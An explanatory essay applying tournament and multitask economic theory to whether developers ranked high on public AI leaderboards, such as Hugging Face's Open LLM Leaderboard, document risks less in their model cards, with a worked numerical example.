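# Do leaders on public AI leaderboards document risks less? What tournament theory predicts for model cards

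## Background on tournaments, leaderboards and model cards

Tournament theory is a branch of economics that studies how hard people work when their rewards depend on how they rank against others. Public AI leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes, look like a natural place to apply it. Developers who compete on them usually publish a model card with each model, a document with a section meant to describe the model's risks, biases and limitations. On the leaderboards discussed here, a model's rank does not depend on what that section contains or whether it has been filled in. The question is whether developers who are ahead write less in it than developers who are behind.

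Leaderboard leaders could plausibly document risks either more or less than other developers. A developer with a comfortable lead has little to gain from another half point on the tests, so it may have time for documentation. But it may have gained that lead by working on the tests instead of documentation. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-source AI projects, describes a similar tension that concerns skill and confidence more than time. People who build accurate models may be more proficient, and therefore better at finding and describing what can go wrong. But a high score may also persuade them that the model works well in general and needs no further checking.

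### Rank-order tournaments

A rank-order tournament is a contest in which rewards depend only on the order of the contestants' results, not on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose Ana and Ben sell kitchens for the same firm, and their manager has promised a bonus to whoever sells more by the end of December. Ana gets the same bonus whether she finishes one kitchen ahead or thirty. A commission would instead pay both of them for every sale. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen first formally modeled this kind of contest in 1981 to explain pay inside firms.

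At the end of November Ana has sold 40 kitchens and Ben 31. Ana is the leader, a contestant who is ahead when choosing further effort, and Ben is the laggard, a contestant who is behind at that moment. The gap, the difference in results so far between a contestant and the nearest rival, is nine kitchens. All of this could change by the middle of December. The labels are useful because Ana and Ben can both see the tally while they still have a month's work to plan.

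Selling kitchens is the ranked task because its results affect a contestant's place. The manager would also like each contestant to write up the faults that customers report, to warn the next buyer. This is an unranked task, which takes effort but doesn't count towards the bonus. Whether the two tasks interfere with each other depends on the work. If an evening of write-ups leaves Ana too tired to ring customers the next morning, this is effort substitution, where more effort on one task makes effort on the other more difficult. If she can do the write-ups when no customer would answer the phone, putting more effort into selling need not reduce them.

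### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 1,045 public leaderboards for foundation models alone, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Software engineers use leaderboards to choose a model, and the people who build models use them to see how their own work compares. Some leaderboards rank models by their results on set tests. Others, which Hugging Face's *Introduction* to its leaderboard documentation calls arenas, rank them by the votes of people who compare two models and pick the better one.

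The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their scores on tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, ran the first edition from May 2023 to June 2024. A team there proposed it after trying to reproduce the published scores of several large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) and finding it nearly impossible. Developers had released scores without the code to check them, or had chosen the prompts and settings that suited their own model best. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts that the team responded by giving every model the same questions in the same order.

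Users of the site submitted the models. Each had to be an open model, one whose files Hugging Face could load and run itself. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for the first edition explains that it left out closed commercial models because their owners can change them at any time behind the interface, and because Hugging Face could not rerun them on its own machines. Meta, Alibaba, start-ups, volunteer collectives and individuals all had models on the leaderboard. Many entries were existing models that somebody had trained a little further, or merges, which combine several models into one. Hugging Face found that some high-ranking entries were the product of more than 20 successive steps of this kind.

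Users could submit models they had not built. The submission code contained a list of models whose authors had asked Hugging Face to keep them off the leaderboard, which would have been unnecessary if only authors could submit. The same model could also appear several times, because users submitted different versions of it, or the same version at different numerical precisions.

Hugging Face then ran the tests on spare capacity in its own computing cluster, using an open-source testing program from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. The results table that Hugging Face kept for the first edition has columns for six tests:

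- ARC, school science questions
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible ending to a passage
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods
- Winogrande, in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems in words

The leaderboard ranked models by the average of their six scores. Hugging Face offered no prize beyond the rank itself, but a high rank brought attention. More than two million people visited the leaderboard in the ten months before the first edition closed. Chakraborti and colleagues note that high performers on such rankings gain legitimacy with users and investors.

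By the summer of 2024, the tests had become less useful for comparing models. Models had reached human level on several of them, so scores bunched together near the top. Some developers had trained their models, knowingly or not, on the test questions or very similar material, which researchers call contamination. MMLU also turned out to contain errors. In June 2024, after evaluating more than 7,400 models, Hugging Face opened a second edition of its leaderboard with six harder tests. According to its *About* page, these cover following exact instructions, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, long chains of reasoning (including murder mysteries), a mixed set of difficult tasks, and a harder version of MMLU.

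The company also changed the way it computed the average. In the first edition a model that guessed at random on a two-option test would score about 50 out of 100, and those 50 points went into its average. The second edition subtracted what guessing would earn:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Correcting for chance turns a raw 50 on a two-option test into 0 and a raw 75 into 50. Hugging Face gives an example with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on a test with open-ended answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages, A leads by 26 to 25. If results below chance count as zero, the corrected averages are about 2 for A and 5 for B. A contestant's place therefore depends partly on a formula that the operator can change.

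When the second edition opened, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct ranked first with an average of 43.02 and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked second with 36.67. They would have ranked the same if the gap had been a hundredth of a point instead of 6.35 points, and in this respect a leaderboard resembles Ana and Ben's bonus. The resemblance is only partial, since visitors could also read the scores, and a big lead may well have impressed them more than a small one.

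The leaderboard no longer runs. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that it was "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to rankings that other groups maintain. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it among archived projects, with over 11,000 models evaluated since 2023, and the first edition's results are still available in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. The company's current offerings are more scattered. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations*, developers can publish results on recognised benchmarks in a model's own repository, the folder that holds its files, and the site displays them on the model's page. Separate communities run leaderboards for particular purposes. Outside Hugging Face, Arena still ranks models by votes. It has published leaderboards for almost three years and ranks hundreds of models across ten arenas.

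### Model cards and their risk section

A model card is a document published with an AI model that describes its uses, tests, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), published in conference proceedings in 2019. They argued that people had no way to learn, before deploying a trained model, what systematic effects its errors would have. They hoped a standard document would let people compare models on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as on the usual measures of performance. They also thought developers would have their own reason to fill it in, since well-informed users could then tell which model suited them.

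*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of the original card. They began with details of the model and its intended use, then covered the data behind it and how its developers had measured its performance, and ended with ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations. Risks came under ethical considerations, which had five headings: data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases.

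On Hugging Face, the model card is the README file, which visitors see first when they open a model's repository. The company released a template in 2022, drawing on earlier cards from universities and industry. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has main sections on the model's details, uses, training, evaluation and environmental impact, along with optional sections such as technical specifications. Risks are covered in another main section, "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". The template defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in how well the model performs for some part of the population. A risk is a problem for society that the model could cause. A limitation is a way the model will probably fail, for which the author can recommend a remedy.

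Under that heading, Hugging Face asks authors one open question, about the "known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model", and asks them to recommend what users should do about those issues. It expects the person who trained the model to help with the limitations, and somebody who understands how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer, a sociologist or a rights advocate, to work on the biases and risks. In a one-person project, the same person fills all these roles. Elsewhere in the card, authors can list foreseeable misuse under "Out-of-Scope Use", and an optional part of the evaluation section covers harms such as violence and threats to privacy or child safety.

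An author can also publish the template without adding anything substantive under the heading. Risk documentation therefore means substantive text in a model card on risks, biases or limitations, not placeholder text.

None of this text counted toward the leaderboard's average, because all six tests in each edition scored the model's answers. This includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model repeats falsehoods. Writing candidly about those falsehoods in the model card would not have raised the model's score.

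The leaderboard required a model card for entry. Hugging Face does not require one for publishing a model, and its *Building a model card* tells authors that they need not include every section. *Added restrictor on model cards and licenses*, an undated change by Clémentine to the first edition's code, made the leaderboard's submission form reject any model that had no card, no licence, or fewer than 200 characters of text in its card. Two hundred characters is about two sentences, which could be about anything, since the code did not check for a section on risks.

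The rule remained in the second edition. In September 2024, a contributor proposed an edit to one model's card under the title *Readme description was too short*. Developers therefore had a competitive reason to write two sentences, but the ranking gave them no reason to write a third. That makes risk documentation an unranked task, like Ana and Ben's fault reports.

### Leaders and high scorers

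Ana knows in December that she is ahead, but the developer of a model near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard may not have known that the model was ahead when writing its card. A high scorer is a model with a high average benchmark score, whether or not its developer knew its rank at that point. Anyone can identify high scorers from the published table. Identifying leaders, whose developers knew they were ahead, also requires information about timing that the table does not contain.

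Part of the difficulty is that the first version of a card came before the official score, because once the admission rule was in force, Hugging Face would run the tests only if some kind of card existed. However, the testing program was open to anyone, so a developer with enough computing power could run it privately and compare the result with the public table. Developers could also revise a card after the score came out. Some entered one variant after another and could write the second card knowing how the first model had done. But if a stranger submitted the model, its developer may never have looked at the ranking.

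A model's rank also falls as newer models overtake it, even though its average score stays the same. A model that led the leaderboard in the summer of 2023 could have a middling score by June 2024, with a model card written during its weeks in first place.

Some developers paid attention to their rank. One person who replied to burtenshaw's announcement was angry at losing a place to compete, and recalled having had the top model among those built on Mistral 7B, a small open model. That developer had led a category but may have been far from the top of the overall table.

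The distinction matters because only some explanations for a link between score and documentation require the developer to know the ranking. A developer can ease off the tests because its lead is safe only if it knows it is leading. But it could get ahead by neglecting the card, or be good at both scoring well and documenting risks, without knowing its rank. When Chakraborti and colleagues compared scores with risk documentation on the first edition, they compared high scorers with low scorers. Testing what leaders do would also require the date of each card or later edit, and the ranking on that date.

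## How being ahead or behind changes effort on the ranked task

On 1 December Ana leads Ben by nine kitchens, with a month left. In the standard economic model of such a contest, they work equally hard, but less hard than if they were level. This result depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real contests, and studies of real contests disagree about what happens when they don't.

### Effort and luck in a single round

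*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models a contestant's output as effort plus luck. Effort is a burden, and each extra unit adds more to the burden than the last. Luck is anything a contestant cannot control, such as a customer who cancels an order. Lazear and Rosen were thinking of the skills workers acquire over a career, but the same algebra fits a month of selling kitchens.

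The winner gets a larger prize than the loser, and the difference is the prize spread, W. Ana and Ben get either the bonus or nothing, so for them W is the bonus.

Effort pays off only by improving the chance of winning. Suppose for now that Ana and Ben start level. Another unit of effort helps Ana most if a close finish is likely, because one more sale then decides the contest. In the model, g measures this. It is the probability density of the difference between the two contestants' luck, so its value at a given number shows how likely the luck difference is to fall near that number. Ana adds effort until the next unit costs as much as she expects it to earn:

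marginal cost of Ana's effort = W × g(Ana's effort − Ben's effort)

Ben solves the same problem. If the two are equally able, they choose the same effort, and the difference in brackets is zero:

marginal cost of effort = W × g(0)

Each then has an even chance of winning, and luck alone decides who does. But neither can gain by trying less hard, because whoever did so would lose more often.

Effort therefore depends on the spread between the prizes, not their level. If the manager gave both contestants an extra thousand dollars, more people would want to enter the contest, but nobody in it would work harder. Effort also depends on the amount of luck. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its typical size halves g(0), and so halves the reward for an extra unit of effort. But Lazear and Rosen note that the contest has a stable solution of this kind only when chance is a significant factor.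 With almost no luck, one contestant could secure the prize with slightly more effort, the rival would respond by adding slightly more, and no pair of choices would leave both with no reason to change.

Nobody is ahead or behind in this model because Lazear and Rosen deliberately limited it to a single period. They also assumed that contestants commit to their effort before they know who their opponent is. To describe Ana and Ben in December, we need to add a second stage.

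### A second stage with a known gap

*Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) analyzes a two-period contest. Both contestants work in the first period, see each other's results, and then work in the second. In the version relevant here, a single prize goes to the contestant with the higher total at the end.

Let d be the gap after the first period. The leader wins unless the laggard's luck in the second period outweighs both the gap and any difference in effort. Each contestant now chooses effort so that:

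marginal cost of effort = W × g(d + leader's effort − laggard's effort)

The right-hand side is the same for both of them. One more sale by Ana changes the winner only if the final totals would otherwise have been about level, and the same is true of one more sale by Ben. There is only one such near tie, with one probability, and winning it is worth W to either of them. If their costs are also the same, they must choose the same effort. The two efforts then cancel out inside the brackets:

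marginal cost of effort = W × g(d)

When luck follows a bell curve, small differences in luck are common and large ones are rare, so g(d) falls as the gap widens. Suppose the difference between Ana's and Ben's luck over a month has a standard deviation of six kitchens. At a gap of three kitchens, the reward for extra effort is 88% of what it would be if they were level. At nine kitchens it is about a third, and at eighteen about 1%. Both slacken, Ana because she will probably win anyway and Ben because he will probably lose anyway. Because the luck is symmetric, the figures would be the same if Ben were ahead.

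The prospect of a gap raises effort in the first period, because a lead is useful later. With the numbers Klein and Schmutzler chose for an experiment, the model predicts an average effort of 32.1 units per period when one large prize depends on the total across periods, and 22.7 when the contest restarts after the first period with half the money at stake each time. So contestants who slacken after a gap opens may still work harder over the whole contest than they would without a running total.

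### Why leaders and laggards may differ

Suppose Ana finds selling easier than Ben does. Lazear and Rosen considered a match between contestants of unequal ability and found that both still face the same marginal benefit from effort. But extra effort is easier for Ana, so she works harder. In real contests, able contestants tend to be ahead, so leaders may work harder than laggards even if being ahead doesn't itself affect effort. An organizer can reduce the difference between contestants by giving the weaker one a head start, as amateur golf does with handicaps.

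Contestants may also be unsure of their own ability and learn about it from the standings. In *Relative Performance Compensation, Contests, and Dynamic Incentives*, Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez (2009) showed that a contestant who does unexpectedly well attributes some of the surprise to luck and the rest to a lasting advantage. If luck and hidden ability vary by the same amount, the contestant attributes half to each. A surprise of 10 points then affects later effort as though it were 15, because the contestant expects another 5 points from the same advantage. As a result, leaders become confident and laggards lose heart sooner than they otherwise would.

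The same paper has a model in which a very large number of contestants compete and a fixed share of them win identical prizes. Each contestant is effectively competing against a threshold, the total needed for a prize. Extra effort is most valuable to contestants who would land close to the threshold with ordinary luck. Plotted against past results, effort forms an upside-down U, with little effort at either end.

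Ana and Ben made equal effort because her lead was the same size as his deficit. With many contestants, distances from the prize threshold can differ, and so can effort. If a hundred people compete for ten prizes, the one in first place may be far above the threshold and able to relax, while the one in eleventh is just below it and has a strong reason to work.

The number of rivals can also affect strong and weak contestants differently. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) models contestants who know their own ability but only the overall distribution of everyone else's. When another rival joins, the weakest contestants hardly react, since they already had almost no chance of winning. Contestants of middling ability cut their effort because the newcomer is probably someone like them, and their expected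 gain was already small. The most able work harder, because they expected to win comfortably and still gain enough to justify the extra effort of staying ahead of a larger field.

The symmetry also depends on luck. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) studies an all-pay auction, a contest without luck. Two players bid money in two stages, the higher total wins the prize, and both pay what they bid. The model predicts that each player stops bidding with a probability equal to the leader's head start as a share of the prize. If they continue, both aim for totals in the same range, so the laggard has to bid more to make up the gap. If the head start is worth half the prize and the laggard has bid nothing so far, the leader is predicted to add an average of 12.5% of the prize's value in the second stage and the laggard 37.5%.

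Klein and Schmutzler also allow for contestants who enjoy winning itself, by adding a personal bonus V to the prize W. If V is larger for someone who has just lost, that person will work harder than the rival, even when both face the same gap and find effort equally hard. A taste for rank can also motivate people when there is no prize, which matters for the Open LLM Leaderboard because Hugging Face offered only the rank.

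### Evidence on laggards

Klein and Schmutzler tested their model on 96 students at the University of Zurich. In each period, the students chose an effort between 0 and 55, with higher effort costing more, and a computer added a random number for luck. Each student played 30 rounds, ten under each of three sets of rules. Under the rules with a single final prize, worth 30 Swiss francs, the formula gives a second-period effort of about 45 when the players are tied, 27.5 when the gap is 40 points (the standard deviation of the difference in their luck), and 6 when the gap is 80.

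Because able people tend to be ahead, Klein and Schmutzler compared leaders and laggards who had made the same effort in the first period, so that only luck separated them. In the second period, average effort was 32.6 units, and laggards made only about 2 units less effort than leaders. Both groups made less effort as the gap widened, but laggards' effort fell faster.

That average is misleading, because 24% of laggards chose no effort at all and 23% chose the maximum. Around 40% of the half who were further behind chose zero, compared with fewer than 10% of the half who were closer, around 30% of whom chose the maximum. So laggards with a realistic chance of winning often tried very hard, which the simple model does not predict.

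When the contest restarted with a new prize in the second period, the pattern reversed. Students who had lost the first period worked about 6 units harder than those who had won it, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. Because the losers had no deficit to make up, this suggests that the deficit, rather than losing itself, discouraged laggards in the single-prize contest.

Goel and colleagues found a similar difference between leaders and laggards in an experiment where 180 undergraduates in Abu Dhabi bid for a prize of 20 dirhams. When players could see each other's exact first bids, laggards were more likely to stop bidding as the gap grew. They estimated that a gap worth half the prize made a laggard about 30 percentage points more likely to add nothing, compared with the 50 points predicted in theory. The same gap made almost no difference for leaders.

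The closest field setting to an AI leaderboard is Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Kaggle scores each submission automatically and immediately posts the score on a public table. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied how contestants respond to such a table. In theory, the table could discourage some contestants and persuade others that they need to keep working.

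In 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000, teams that fell further behind the top score were more likely to quit. For every standard deviation between a team's best score and the best score overall, a submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be the team's last, a large increase given that only about 6% of all submissions were a team's last. But weak teams both fall behind and have less reason to continue, so the gap may not have caused all of the increase.

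Lemus and Marshall also looked at what happened just after a team noticeably raised the top score. Such a jump comes closer to isolating the effect of the gap, because it leaves the other teams' ability unchanged. Submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that later finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the others submitted about 4% less. This fits the idea that a new leader discourages weak rivals and spurs strong ones. The comparison is partly circular, though, since teams that respond by submitting more are also more likely to finish in the top ten.

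Contestants can become discouraged before they fall behind, just from seeing their opponents. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025) covers 1,677 coders in 38 matches on Topcoder, a site for programming contests. Topcoder sorts coders into two divisions by skill rating, so two coders with almost the same rating can face very different opponents if they are on opposite sides of the dividing line. Comparing these coders confirmed that coders perform worse against much stronger opponents.

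The main evidence on the other side comes from Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez, who obtained records from a manufacturer that ran sales contests among the independent retailers of its products. In the first contest, in 2002, 500 retailers in eight regions competed for 50 prizes of $3,000, about half a typical retailer's annual profit. The manufacturer ranked retailers by their sales relative to an individual target. Every month it told each retailer its rank, but not anyone else's sales.

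Retailers outside the prize places worked harder the further behind they were. Each place below the last prize was associated with about 4 more points of sales a month, although the estimate is not very precise. When the analysis allowed for a nonlinear effect, effort peaked about 70 places below the prizes and then began to fall.

This seems to contradict the quitting on Kaggle, but the contest rules could have hidden retailers who gave up. The manufacturer eliminated anyone who fell short of 70% of a monthly target or bought fewer than 150 units, and 419 of the 500 retailers had gone by the end of 2002. A retailer that stopped trying would soon have disappeared from the data. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez acknowledge that they observed very few retailers far behind, and suggest that laggards may also have overestimated their chances. Retailers who knew only their rank could not tell whether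 ten places meant ten sales or a thousand, whereas Kaggle teams could see the exact difference in scores.

### The effect of publishing a ranking

A public ranking could reduce total effort if it makes laggards quit. Lemus and Marshall used a model of when teams decide to submit again to estimate how Kaggle contestants would have behaved without a public leaderboard. They estimated that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, mostly because strong teams submitted more. The benefit was larger when another attempt took more effort relative to the prize, because contestants who cannot see the standings tend to stop too early in that situation.

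These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so Lemus and Marshall also set up 44 contests for students on Kaggle and gave a random half of them a public leaderboard. Contests with a leaderboard again had more submissions and higher top scores.

Goel and colleagues found no such benefit from more detailed information. They compared four ways of reporting the first bids: the exact amount, whether the rival bid at least 5 dirhams, whether the rival bid at least 10, and who was ahead. Under all four, the two players together spent 7% to 9% more than the prize was worth, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Because all four gave players some information, the experiment didn't compare having a ranking with having none. Goel and colleagues also note that Lemus and Marshall's result contrasts with that of another experiment on public leaderboards, so the benefit may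 not be general.

Organizers can also change what the standings are worth during a contest, but the effect depends heavily on how they design the interim prize. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) proposed prizes that depend on the course of the contest as well as the final ranking. They found, both in their estimates and in a randomized trial, that such prizes can significantly improve results. In Klein and Schmutzler's model, by contrast, simply moving some of the money into a first-period prize reduces total effort, because less is left to reward a lead.

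### Evidence on leaders

The sales contests give the clearest evidence that leaders ease off. The more places a retailer could drop and still win a prize, the less it sold. Each additional place was associated with a drop of about 55 points a month, compared with average sales of about 685 points before the contest. The contest raised sales by 168 points, or 24.5%, relative to the change among retailers who had not entered. A lead of three places was therefore associated with a drop about as large as the contest's average benefit.

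This happened even though leaders still had to meet each monthly minimum or lose a prize they were about to win. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez compared each retailer with itself over time, so permanent differences in ability do not explain the result. They also checked that it was not just lucky months followed by ordinary ones. Still, the data come from one company in one country, and distance in ranking places is only a rough measure of how safe a retailer's lead was.

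In laboratory experiments, leaders reduced their effort less than the theory predicts. In Klein and Schmutzler's study, leaders cut their effort as the gap widened, but by less than they would have if they cared only about money. The discrepancy was greater in Goel and colleagues' auction. The theory predicts that leaders whose lead was worth half the prize, over a rival who had bid nothing, would add 12.5% of the prize's value. The paper estimates that they added about 40%, close to the 39% that laggards added. These estimates are imprecise because bids varied widely for reasons unrelated to the gap.

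One possible reason is that people like being first. Gill, Kissova and colleagues (2016), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, tested this on 306 students at Oxford who did a repetitive task in groups of 17. Everyone earned the same flat wage regardless of effort or rank. In most sessions, the students learned their rank after each round. The computer broke ties at random, so Gill and colleagues could compare students who had performed equally well but received different ranks.

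Students who came first put in 21% more effort in the next round than the average for students who received rankings. Those who came last put in 12% more, and those in the middle 11% less. This U shape is the reverse of the upside-down U that Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez derived for people who want a prize. Even the students in the middle worked harder than students in other sessions who received no ranking. Whether students learned their ranks in private or in front of the group made no difference.

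Gill and colleagues' students started every round from zero, so they had no lead to protect. The experiment shows that coming first is motivating in itself, but it cannot show whether that motivation would persist if a lead were so large that further work was pointless. The result also does not fully agree with Klein and Schmutzler's restarted contest, where the previous loser worked harder than the previous winner. In that contest, the winner had already collected a prize, and only two people competed, so losing to one opponent may have felt quite different from coming last of 17.

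Results from Topcoder also suggest that strong contestants do not always reduce their effort. Boudreau and colleagues analyzed 755 Topcoder contests from 2005 to 2007, in which 2,775 coders had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site randomly assigned coders to rooms of up to 20 people and paid the top two in each room. When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the scores of the least skilled stayed about the same and most other coders did worse. Only the most highly rated, fewer than 5% of the sample, did better. These results closely match the model's predictions.

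Everyone in a Topcoder room starts with no points, so a high rating doesn't give a contestant a lead. Boudreau and colleagues measured how strong contestants respond to more competition, while Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez measured how contestants respond when their lead becomes safer. Both results could hold for the same person, who might work harder when rivals arrive and less hard once those rivals have fallen behind.

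The disagreement over how a lead affects effort is harder to resolve. Retailers with a lead of a few places sharply reduced their effort, while students in Abu Dhabi with a large lead kept bidding almost as though they had none. The retailers had months to notice that they were safe and a business to run in the meantime, but the students had nothing to do in the laboratory except play the next round.

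## What the theory predicts for work the ranking does not count

The contest records cover only sales, so they don't show what the retailers who eased off once they were safely in the prize places did with their spare time. Predicting what developers write in their model cards requires a model with two tasks, only one of which affects the ranking. Economists first built such a model for employees and later extended it to contests.

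### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when such pay would cause that neglect.

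In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher adds effort to basic skills until the burden of the next unit equals the bonus for it. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher stops as soon as more of it would become a burden. Effort on it can still be above zero, because they assume that people enjoy some work and that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay.

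Whether the bonus reduces this unpaid effort depends on how the two tasks interact. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. Let C₁₂ be how much harder another unit of one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. If the bonus rate rises by one unit, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that effort on the unpaid task changes by:

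−C₁₂ / (C₁₁ × C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive under their assumptions, so the sign depends on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and a bonus for basic skills draws effort away from higher-order thinking. If it is zero, the bonus has no effect on the unpaid task. If it is negative, work on each task makes the other easier, and the bonus increases effort on both.

In the extreme case, the worker cares only about the total number of hours worked. Even a tiny bonus for one task then leads the worker to put all effort into it, because an hour on the unpaid task is just as burdensome and earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodeling a home. The owner could pay extra for finishing on time, but has no way to measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the owner does best to pay a fixed sum with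 no bonus for punctuality.

Their evidence is indirect. They cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show anybody neglecting work they weren't paid for.

An employer can therefore encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the measured one. A leaderboard's operator usually can't do this because, as *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out, the operator doesn't control the attention and reputation that come with a high rank. But a wide gap between contestants can have the same effect as a pay cut, because it reduces the reward for working on the score and so makes an unranked task relatively more attractive.

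### From bonuses to prizes

Franckx, D'Amato and Brose (2004), in *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments*, added multiple tasks to Lazear and Rosen's contest. The organizer gives each task a weight, adds up the weighted results, and awards the prize to the contestant with the higher total. If contestants don't mind risk, each one chooses effort on every task so that:

weight × W × g = net private cost of one more unit of effort on that task

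As before, W is the prize spread and g measures how likely a near tie is. An unranked task has a weight of zero, so the left-hand side is zero. The contestant does the task only until it stops being worthwhile for its own sake. The prize still matters indirectly if the tasks are substitutes, because time spent on the ranked task makes effort on the unranked one harder, which raises the right-hand side. Franckx and colleagues were looking for the best weights, and they solved the model only for contestants who are level.

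In *Contests with Multi‐tasking*, Clark and Konrad (2007) studied contests in which two people compete on several tasks, all of which count, and a contestant must win a certain number of them to get the prize. The chance of winning a task equals the contestant's share of the total effort on it. With a single task, each contestant puts in effort worth a quarter of the prize. With three tasks, of which a contestant must win two, their formula gives effort worth an eighth of the prize on each task. If a leaderboard made documentation one of three such tasks, documentation would get as much effort as either of the others. The model doesn't cover work that the contest ignores, but it suggests how much difference counting that work could make.

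Even a contest that counts documentation might reward it too little. *Multi prizes for multi tasks* (Tang and Xu, 2017) studies contests in which one contestant's work can also affect a rival's results. A risk section could help a rival that reads it and fixes the same fault in its own model. When the prize depends on a combined total, contestants put too little effort into tasks that help their rivals, because that help counts against them in the ranking. Tang and Xu show that a separate prize for each task can correct this.

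Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI tests in a recent paper, *Strategic Evaluation*. They prove that a fixed, published set of tests cannot motivate a developer to work on anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws tests at random from a private set, a developer has reason to prepare for anything it thinks might come up. Their theorem is about what models can do, not how they are documented, but the Open LLM Leaderboard's fixed tests gave developers no reason to work on documentation either.

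### A worked example with two developers

The following example is an original illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers above. Two developers compete for a prize W on a leaderboard. Each chooses an amount of ranked effort, e, and an amount of documentation, r. Documentation is worth b per unit to the developer who writes it, whatever the reason. Together the two tasks cost:

e²/2 + r²/2 + k·e·r

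The number k corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's C₁₂. When k is between 0 and 1, the tasks are substitutes. Each developer maximizes W times its chance of winning, plus b·r, minus this cost.

Suppose one developer is ahead by a gap of d. As in the one-task contest, both face the same chance of a near tie, so they choose the same effort and their choices satisfy two conditions:

W·g(d) = e + k·r

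b = r + k·e

The condition for documentation can be rearranged as r = b − k·e. A developer with no interest in the ranking would write b units, and each unit of ranked effort takes k units away from that. Solving the two equations together gives:

r = (b − k·W·g(d)) / (1 − k²)

e = (W·g(d) − k·b) / (1 − k²)

Now let k = 0.5, b = 1 and W = 6, and suppose the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

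| Gap | Ranked effort (each developer) | Documentation (each developer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

The basic model predicts that the leader and the laggard write the same amount of documentation at any given gap, and that both write the least when the race is close. Once the gap passes about 2.6, neither finds it worthwhile to work on the score, and both write the full unit.

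If the prize W were above about 10, both developers in a level race would leave the risk section blank, even though they would gain something by filling it in.

If the tasks are complements, the pattern reverses. Suppose a developer runs extra tests to improve the score, and those tests also uncover failures that are easy to write up. With k = −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, each developer writes 2.13 units in a level race and 1.82 at a gap of 2.

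Some evidence suggests that the race near the top has become tighter. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tracked scores on Arena, a vote-based ranking, from July 2024 to September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. If scoring and documentation are substitutes, the basic model predicts that documentation near the top should have become thinner over this period, for the leader as well as its pursuers.

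### When leaders document less

The equation r = b − k·e applies separately to each developer that does some of both tasks. If two developers gain equally from documentation and have the same positive k, the one that works harder on its score writes less documentation. Predicting which one documents less then amounts to predicting which one works harder on its score.

In the basic model the answer is neither, because another unit of ranked effort earns W·g(d) for both of them. To let them differ, replace W·g(d) with m, the amount that another unit of ranked effort earns a developer in its own position:

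r = (b − k·m) / (1 − k²)

The leader writes less than the laggard if k is positive and the leader has the larger m. With k and b as before, a developer near the top with m = 1.5 would write 0.33 units, and one further down with m = 0.6 would write 0.93.

On a leaderboard with thousands of models, m could well be larger near the top. Chen and colleagues consider leaderboards where only the first-placed model, or only the top few, earn anything. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) studies a similar arrangement in college admissions, where an applicant's chance of a place jumps at certain ranks and stays flat between them. With any prize threshold, extra effort helps most near the cut-off.

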